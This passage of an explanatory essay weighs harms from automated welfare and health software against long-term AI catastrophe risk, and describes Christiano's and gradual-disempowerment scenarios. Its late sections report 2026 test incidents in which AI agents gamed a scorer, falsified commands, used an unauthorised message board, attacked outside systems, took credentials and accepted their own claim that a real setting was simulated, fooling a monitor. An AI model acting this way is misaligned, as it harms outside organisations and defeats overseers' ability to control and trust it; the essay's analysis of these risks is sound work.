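The median is six years. Some relief came sooner. The Idaho judge blocked cuts early on, and Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings in 2015. But all seven cases ended in at least a provisional win, and the table can't include people who never found out that software had decided against them. A settlement also can't give a disabled person back the 24 hours of care they lost each week.

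The objection is therefore strongest against rules that treat every automated decision alike. Most of the gain in the veterans' example would come from approving valid claims faster, so lawmakers could let agencies automate approvals with light checks and require stricter checks for automated decisions to refuse a claim, cut a benefit or accuse someone of wrongdoing. They could also require agencies to keep paying benefits and delay collecting debts until a person has decided the appeal. Slow courts would then do much less harm, and agencies would have a reason to want appeals resolved quickly.

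## Do these harms deserve more attention than long-term risks?

Some of the best-known AI researchers fear that future AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Lawmakers have limited time for writing rules on AI, and these researchers want them to spend more of it on these dangers. Critics reply that such scenarios are speculation, and that discussing them takes attention away from people whom software is already harming, through wrongful debts or refused visas, for example.

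People often call the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that these labels mix up four distinctions: how capable the AI is, when its effects arise, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Each distinction is a matter of degree, and the four don't always go together.

| | Capability of the AI | Timing | Certainty | Extremity |
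|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Arithmetic | Past | Documented | False debts for hundreds of thousands |
| Xinjiang's police platform | Mostly simple rules, as far as anyone knows | Present | Well documented, though China denies it | Mass detention |
| Biased credit scores that widen wealth gaps | Ordinary risk scores | Decades | Plausible | Lasting harm to whole groups |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Far beyond welfare software | Unknown | Disputed | Possibly everyone |

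Xinjiang shows that crude technology can contribute to extreme harm. The credit example involves today's systems but very long-lasting effects, a kind of problem that Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger in advance. Many people who worry about catastrophe now think it could come within years, so timing distinguishes the two sides even less well than it did. They disagree mainly about how to weigh harms that are certain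 against harms that are more extreme but uncertain.

### The case for putting present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the harms that companies were already causing. Their examples included worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most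 affected, such as migrants and gig workers, to have a say.

They warned that describing software as a mind shifts blame away from its makers: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Government lawyers later tried this kind of shift when they blamed ChatGPT in the humanities grants case.

The welfare scandals strengthen the case for giving these harms more attention than long-term risks. The harm certainly happened, courts and inquiries have counted many of the victims, and some of the remedies are simple, such as confirming a debt with an employer before collecting it. An agency can also test a remedy by rechecking a sample of cases, which nobody can do for a measure against extinction.

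Some critics add that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't ...*, a late-2023 essay by someone who works in AI governance and leans towards worrying about extinction, quotes a *Nature* editorial saying that such talk "plays into the tech companies' agenda". A company's warnings about its future products also advertise how powerful they will be, and regulators focused on those products may ask fewer questions about the current ones.

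This may be true of some companies, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people warning about these risks, left his job at Google to do so. The suspicion also has little to do with most of the systems that harmed people in welfare and health care. Talk of extinction might help OpenAI avoid questions about its training data, but it is hard to see how it helped Michigan's unemployment agency or Cigna.

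In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on "Against Predictive Optimization", give a different reason to put present harms first. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, profoundly but over decades, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology. They also expect people to remain in control of AI. If they are right, discrimination, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe, because these harms come from people using AI to advance their own interests.

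They note that most systems for predicting individual behaviour still use decades-old statistical methods, which they take as evidence of slow adoption. They attribute this largely to caution where mistakes have serious consequences. But caution varies between institutions, and the DOGE engineer had his contracts script working on his second day. Their confidence in human control has also been harder to share since 2026, when AI agents under test broke into real organisations' computers.

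### The case for preparing for catastrophe

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

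The statement is a single sentence with no argument. It shows that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but not how likely they think it is. Surveys give a rough idea. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the median respondent in one survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

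The signatories were not necessarily asking anyone to neglect present harms. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should address both immediate risks and the threat to human existence. He compared AI to pandemics, which few people thought about before Covid-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions.

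Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes an older, philosophical case for prioritizing existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten humanity with premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might live for another billion years. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

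Permanence also changes how a society can protect itself. Governments usually learn from failures, as Australia eventually did from Robodebt, though its slowness left many people badly hurt. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure, so the precautions would have to work the first time.

Laws also take years to prepare. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years after the EU adopted it. If AI improves quickly, a government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger may not have time to respond.

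Researchers can now test safeguards on working AI agents, although the results may not carry over to much more capable ones. This makes the objection that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology that doesn't exist weaker than it was in 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Bostrom also warns against treating an uncertain danger as a small one. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, it isn't safe to enter. Reassuring calculations can also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, mostly because of the possible flaw. This is a reason to distrust very low estimates, but alarming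 analyses can be flawed too, so it doesn't justify believing very high ones.

### What is a small cut in extinction risk worth?

Suppose a donor can pay either for better hospital software that is sure to save 5,000 lives or for research that slightly reduces the chance of extinction. The donor could compare them by expected lives saved, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the reduction in the chance of losing them. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation, while cutting it by one in 10 million saves 800.

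Bostrom would also count people not yet born. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, each for a century, there would be 10,000 trillion future lives.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, people alive now | Expected lives saved, future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 | 1,000 |

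If the donor counts only people alive now, the research does far more good than the hospital software in the first row and less in the second. The two are equal if the research cuts the risk of extinction by one in 1.6 million. So the case for working to prevent extinction doesn't have to depend on future generations, but if they aren't counted, the project has to make a fairly large difference.

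Nobody can measure how large a difference a project makes. To detect a fall in extinction risk from 1% to 0.99% in an ordinary randomised trial, researchers would need about 15 million Earths in each group. They have to estimate the cut by multiplying two guesses, the chance of extinction without the project and the share of that chance the project would remove:

- A 5% risk, of which the project removes one part in 500, gives a cut of one in 10,000.
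- A 0.5% risk, of which it removes one part in 50,000, gives a cut of one in 10 million.

The second answer is a thousand times smaller than the first. A factor of ten comes from disagreement about the danger, and a factor of 100 comes from disagreement about what the project can achieve, which gets much less attention in public debate.

A policy meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe could increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely, partly because many products would then share the weaknesses of the same model. If a policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves an expected 160,000 lives, compared with 800,000 if the cut were certain. If the two chances are equal, the expected saving is zero.

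They reject this whole method of setting policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither approach works for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Bostrom agrees that no rigorous method gives precise probabilities for such events, but denies that the risks are therefore negligible. Both points seem right. A donor can use expected value to see what follows from their assumptions, and how far those would have to change before the other project looked better, but not to find out which assumptions are true.

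### Should tiny probabilities decide?

In the last row of the table, the research almost certainly achieves nothing, yet counting future people makes it worth 1,000 lives. Many people find this absurd. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a mugger who claims to have magical powers and promises the philosopher Pascal a huge reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but however small a probability he gives it, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying look like the better bet.

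*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, arguing that even an everyday action has a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's whole future. If tiny probabilities of enormous gains always take priority, it is hard to explain why Pascal shouldn't buy the drink.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* lists versions of this idea from 1761 to 2019. Ignoring small probabilities works badly when small effects add up. A government that ignored any project that would cut a risk by only one in 10 million could reject a thousand such projects one at a time, although together they might have cut the risk by one in 10,000.

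Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that it is better to accept the strange conclusion, because avoiding it leads to worse ones. For example, suppose you are certain to save one life. Someone offers to multiply the number of lives by ten if you accept a 1% relative reduction in your chance of saving them. This seems a good trade, and it seems equally good each time the offer is repeated. After 2,000 trades, your chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. If you refuse that final gamble, you must also refuse at least one of the trades that led to it, and it is hard to say which one was a mistake.

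Accepting all of these gambles also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that if we should always accept them, we should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however remote, to any certain finite reward. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

The puzzle matters less for AI policy than it might seem. If the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 5%, a government can take it seriously without any unusual theory, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without one. The objection is much stronger against someone who admits that a project has almost no chance of helping and defends it only by multiplying that chance by trillions of future lives.

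### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Many critics think attention to extinction risk draws attention away from present harms. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the catalogue of AI failures in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", said in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative distracts us" from problems people could start working on immediately. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't ...* collects several such claims and notes that neither the critics nor their opponents had offered much evidence.

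Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

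The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, their rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
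|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual cutoff of 0.05, chance alone could produce three or four false discoveries.

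Only one of the six effects supports the distraction theory. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the cutoff. The effect did not reappear in the larger third study, where participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The paper's title is a little too confident for such mixed results, but the results do make a large effect on public opinion unlikely, at least in the short term.

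The experiments could not show what happens when people have to choose. A participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

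Warnings of extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for groups that want to influence public opinion on AI, so they have reason to find out which messages work, but also to promote their own approach.

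### Funding and lawmaking

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't ...* also looks at grants from two large US foundations to organisations that work on present harms. Three of these grants had a successor in 2023, the year that extinction became front-page news. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covered gives these figures:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
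|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised over $200 million for work on present harms. This is good evidence that funding did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that no money moved away from this work, because foundations can take months to approve a grant and the essay lists no successor to two other grants from 2021.

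Grants for present harms could rise even if warnings about extinction drew some attention away from them. Suppose funders spend $100 million on AI's risks, including $60 million on present harms. Interest in AI then doubles the total to $200 million, but the share for present harms falls to 40%. Present harms now get $80 million, which is $20 million more than before but $40 million less than they would have received at the old share. To tell whether the warnings raised or lowered funding for present harms, we would need to know what funders would have done without them.

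The evidence on lawmaking is similarly mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive", although she had warned that talk of extinction diverts lawmakers' attention. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency, but introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

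The clearest sign of competition for attention comes from the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. *Big bang, low bar* describes how existential risk had by then become a topic in the White House and Downing Street. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those governments do their part, but Robodebt had shown that a government could fail to do so for years.

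All of this evidence stops in 2023, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A better study would track committee hearings, regulators' staffing, and grants over several years, and compare countries where extinction became a major political topic with countries where it did not.

### Who has to choose?

The essay on distraction concludes that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, because agreement on that would settle the rest. Such agreement would settle much of the dispute between donors, but not what a welfare agency should do. An agency that takes money from people who don't owe it has a duty to stop and repay them, whatever the chance of extinction. Bostrom allows for such duties. He offers reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb for people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and accepts that there are other moral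 ends.

Most institutions that run decision systems have little influence over advanced AI. A hospital can fix its sepsis alerts but can't make a future model controllable, so it would gain nothing by neglecting the alerts to worry about extinction. A foundation with uncommitted money, a researcher choosing a career or a legislature planning its year does have to choose between working on present harms and working on long-term risks.

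Legislatures can adopt some measures that help with both problems. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting whistleblowers, requiring reports of harmful incidents and building technical expertise in government, however AI develops. Other measures help with one problem and may worsen the other. Letting anyone download and modify powerful models spreads power more widely but makes a dangerous model impossible to recall. Licensing only a few companies keeps recall possible but concentrates power in those companies.

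The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy gradually, but thinks its dangers are unusual enough to justify stopping companies from releasing some products. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply that such restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones. They would rather help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own systems, and screen orders for synthetic biological materials an attacker might need. They admit that the US government is bad at this steady, cooperative work. This seriously weakens the plan, because a government that can't maintain ordinary defences may need the extra months.

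This conflict hardly affects the rules that would have prevented the worst welfare scandals. Licensing the most powerful models would not have covered Idaho's spreadsheet, and requiring agencies to confirm a debt before collecting it would not make advanced AI harder to control.

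## Do present harms and long-term scenarios share causes?

Several researchers argue that the harms caused by bad welfare software and a possible AI catastrophe have causes in common. In their account, an institution hands decisions to a system that optimizes a measurable proxy for what people want. The people who would have caught its mistakes lose their jobs, their authority or the information they need. By the time the harm is obvious, the change is hard to reverse. If the researchers are right, reforms that protect people from bad welfare software could plausibly also make a catastrophe less likely, which would make a legislature's choice easier.

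Michigan's unemployment agency fits this description well. Its software treated mismatched wage figures as fraud, the agency had laid off nearly everyone who could have checked the findings, and the victims waited years for a settlement. But Michigan did stop the automatic findings, whereas in the long-term scenarios nobody can stop the system. Researchers give different reasons for this.

### Getting what you measure

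In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano notes that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes every week, but not the crimes it prevents. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so he expects institutions to improve much faster at reaching measurable goals than at reaching the goals they really care about. For example, a police force might eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them.

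Suppose a welfare agency lets software choose whichever of two debt letters brings in more money. It sends each letter to 1,000 people, of whom 500 owe $1,000 and 500 owe nothing but receive the same demand.

| | Clear letter | Confusing letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who owe the money and pay | 500 | 500 |
| People who owe nothing but pay | 50 | 300 |
| Money collected | $550,000 | $800,000 |

The software will choose the confusing letter, although nobody told it to mislead anyone. The extra $250,000 comes entirely from people who owe nothing.

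MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules and could not learn in this way. Officials saw the money come in and kept the systems running. These cases therefore support Christiano's claim that institutions pursue what they can measure, but they can't show how much worse this becomes when software searches for ways to improve the measured results.

Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness fits this stage, since a better target removed most of its bias. Later, he argues, the system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they hand the repairs to machines that also pursue measurable goals. He adds that countries that slow down fall behind, and that people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. The older cases don't support this part of the argument. Robodebt's flaw was simple,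 and it lasted because officials ignored the people who pointed it out.

Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that sought power for itself would perform well because good results would earn it trust and more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour would then favour systems that are good at looking harmless. Many of these systems might behave well until a war or a major cyberattack, then fail together when people could no longer recover. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. A welfare formula couldn't behave this way, so the older cases aren't evidence for or against this scenario.

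In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons people might be unable to take work back from AI. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. Michigan had a mild version of the first problem after it laid off its investigators, but MiDAS had no means of blocking the state when it intervened.

### Many small failures or one large one

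*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive and accumulative routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single superhuman AI with the wrong goal quickly overwhelms humanity. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause separate, limited harms, which spread and make each other worse. Society becomes less able to correct them, until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

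She imagines this happening in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can no longer coordinate a response, and they slide into wars.

The older cases support the first stage of this route, since many institutions were doing limited harm at the same time. Errors also spread on a small scale. One false face recognition match passed between police in three Maryland counties, and MiDAS's fraud findings came up when people applied for jobs. But there is no sign that wrongful debts in Michigan made a bank or a hospital less stable.

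One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent, because economies recovered.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out the opposition it would provoke. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for temporary recoveries. Still, the welfare scandals support Jedlička's objection. The Dutch government resigned, and Australia cancelled or refunded the debts and paid compensation. Opposition came too late for many victims, but it grew as more people learned of the harm.

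### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why opposition might stop working. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in that position, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose out to rivals that did not.

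Their argument consists of six claims, and the welfare and health cases give little or no support to the last two.

| Claim | Support from the welfare and health cases |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but not automatically | Good. Several governments corrected their mistakes, but only under pressure |
| They do so because people vote and make choices, and because they need people's work | Mixed |
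| Relying less on people weakens both kinds of influence | Some. Agencies replaced officials who could have made exceptions |
| AI will follow harmful incentives more effectively | Some. Simple automation made refusals and debt letters much cheaper |
| Failures in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse | Little |
| People lose the power to command resources or influence events | None |

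The evidence is mixed on whether people need economic value to be safe from the state. Governments treated people on benefits, many of whom pay little tax, in ways they might not have dared to treat most taxpayers, which suggests that economic value does protect people. But disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas won in court although neither state depended on their work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those courts belonged to states that still needed most of their citizens, and no one can test that reply until states stop needing them.

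Governments may also prefer software to officials because it won't challenge an order out of conviction. In Xinjiang, exhausted officers sometimes cleared people after a cursory check, which a fully automated system might not have done. The cases also support the warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it isn't enough for each AI system to do what its operator asks, since Robodebt's software caused harm while following its instructions exactly.

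### The case against a common cause

Kasirzadeh quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from the ethical concerns of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the reply to the 2023 pause letter. There is good reason to separate these concerns, because most of the systems that harmed welfare claimants and patients were too weak for their task, whereas an AI takeover would require a system capable enough to defeat the people trying to control it.

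The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills the people who might turn it off.

Solving one problem doesn't necessarily help with the other. Using fortnightly wage records would have prevented most of Robodebt's errors without making an AI takeover any less likely. A government might respond to bad welfare software by buying much more capable AI, which would make fewer mistakes but could be harder to control. Perfect obedience wouldn't have prevented Robodebt's harms either, because an obedient AI would have sent the letters as instructed.

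This is a strong objection to treating welfare errors as an early stage of an AI takeover. It is much weaker against the gradual scenarios, which don't require any AI system to have plans of its own.

### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside team that spent six days at the company, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

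Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

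OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of its Claude models that also went wrong. In each, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

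Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

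### What the incidents share with the older cases

Both companies trusted a setting they had not checked well enough. This was overreach, although the barrier around the model was inadequate, whereas in Robodebt the calculation itself was. A better barrier would not have fully solved the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

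OpenAI's agents also pursued a proxy. When they could not do the task, they tried to raise their score instead. The company's models rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The script that evaluated veterans' contracts had a similar weakness, because it issued a verdict on the ceiling lifts without any information about them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board about six weeks before the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the company repaired the affected software and restarted its tests. Australian officials likewise corrected individual debts and kept averaging incomes, but they did so for years and with much clearer advice that they were wrong.

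### What is new

Robodebt did damage because it could not work out what people had earned, whereas OpenAI's agents did damage because they were good enough to find previously unknown security flaws. The agents also interfered with the records that a reviewer would rely on. METR found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although the ones it saw were small trials and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. By contrast, an investigator examining MiDAS had no reason to suspect that the software had altered its own files.

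Automated reviewers can accept a system's output too readily, which resembles automation bias in human reviewers. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of danger, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the setting was simulated.

So capable systems, as well as weak ones, now cause harm, but it is less clear that they have goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, but some of OpenAI's agents risked failing at their own tasks to help the others. Some also collected login details and access that might be useful to the group later. This roughly fits the paperclip argument, in which a narrow goal is enough to make an AI seek resources. A system may therefore be dangerous without having any goals beyond those its developers gave it.

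Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that later models could join the operation and protect it. Her percentage is an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring how close an event is to takeover. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but she suspects they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer.

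The older systems have still hurt far more people. Robodebt made unlawful demands on hundreds of thousands of people. By comparison, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face.

### Which remedies serve both concerns?

| Remedy | Welfare and health software | Capable agents |
|---|---|---|
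| Testing before use | Can find many errors without harming anyone | Necessary, but the test itself can do harm |
| Incident reports | Useful | Useful |
| Liability | Can compensate victims, usually late | Can punish small failures, but not an extinction |
| Power to switch off | Works if staff can take over | Works if the agents can't interfere |
| Research on models' goals | Almost no use for formulas and scores | Addresses a main cause |

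An agency can test a benefits formula on old cases without hurting anyone, but the agent incidents all happened during tests, because measuring a dangerous ability usually means letting the model use it. The two kinds of system also need different tests, and a system could pass either one and fail the other. A risk score has to be accurate for the people it will be used on. Anthropic's checks missed the problem because they had never included a security exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

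Incident reports help more directly with both present harms and long-term risks. The unpublished rulings against Robodebt show that secrecy can do harm, and reports on agents can alert other companies before they make the same mistake. The two kinds of report need different details. A welfare agency should report how many decisions it reversed and why. For agents, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that some official reporting processes were still underdeveloped, although a draft EU code already asked companies to analyse root causes.

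Kasirzadeh suggests pairing central oversight of the most advanced AI with a system in which regulators in each sector share data on harms, much as financial regulators watch for a wider crisis. The sector data would help patients and claimants even if there were never a threat of collapse.

Voluntary disclosure may leave out a great deal. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted to officials that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has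 published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit also shows the limits of liability. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. A court might count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter much more. Lawsuits have won money for victims of welfare software, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability can therefore help prevent extinction only by making smaller failures expensive.

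Liability may also discourage honest reporting. The METR team acknowledged that its findings might make AI companies less willing to invite outsiders in after an incident, and took this into account when editing its report. Legislators could encourage reporting by punishing companies more heavily for concealing an incident than for having one and reporting it promptly.

Being able to switch a system off is useful in both settings if someone is willing to do it. Amsterdam could stop its welfare pilot easily because it still had caseworkers who knew the job. An agency that has dismissed its staff may keep faulty software running because it has no other way to process claims. With capable agents, developers also have to prevent the agents from accessing the controls. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems and read login details for its security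 monitoring tool, so a developer can't assume that its controls will still work during an incident.

Research on models' goals mainly serves the long-term concern, but it now also serves the security of present agents. It has had some success. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case. Such research would not have helped with Robodebt, because that system had no goals to study.

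It would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that no single system or event causes that kind of loss of control, so preventing it falls largely to those who bring AI into society rather than to its developers. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. A welfare agency could similarly record how many of its staff could still make each automated decision without the software.
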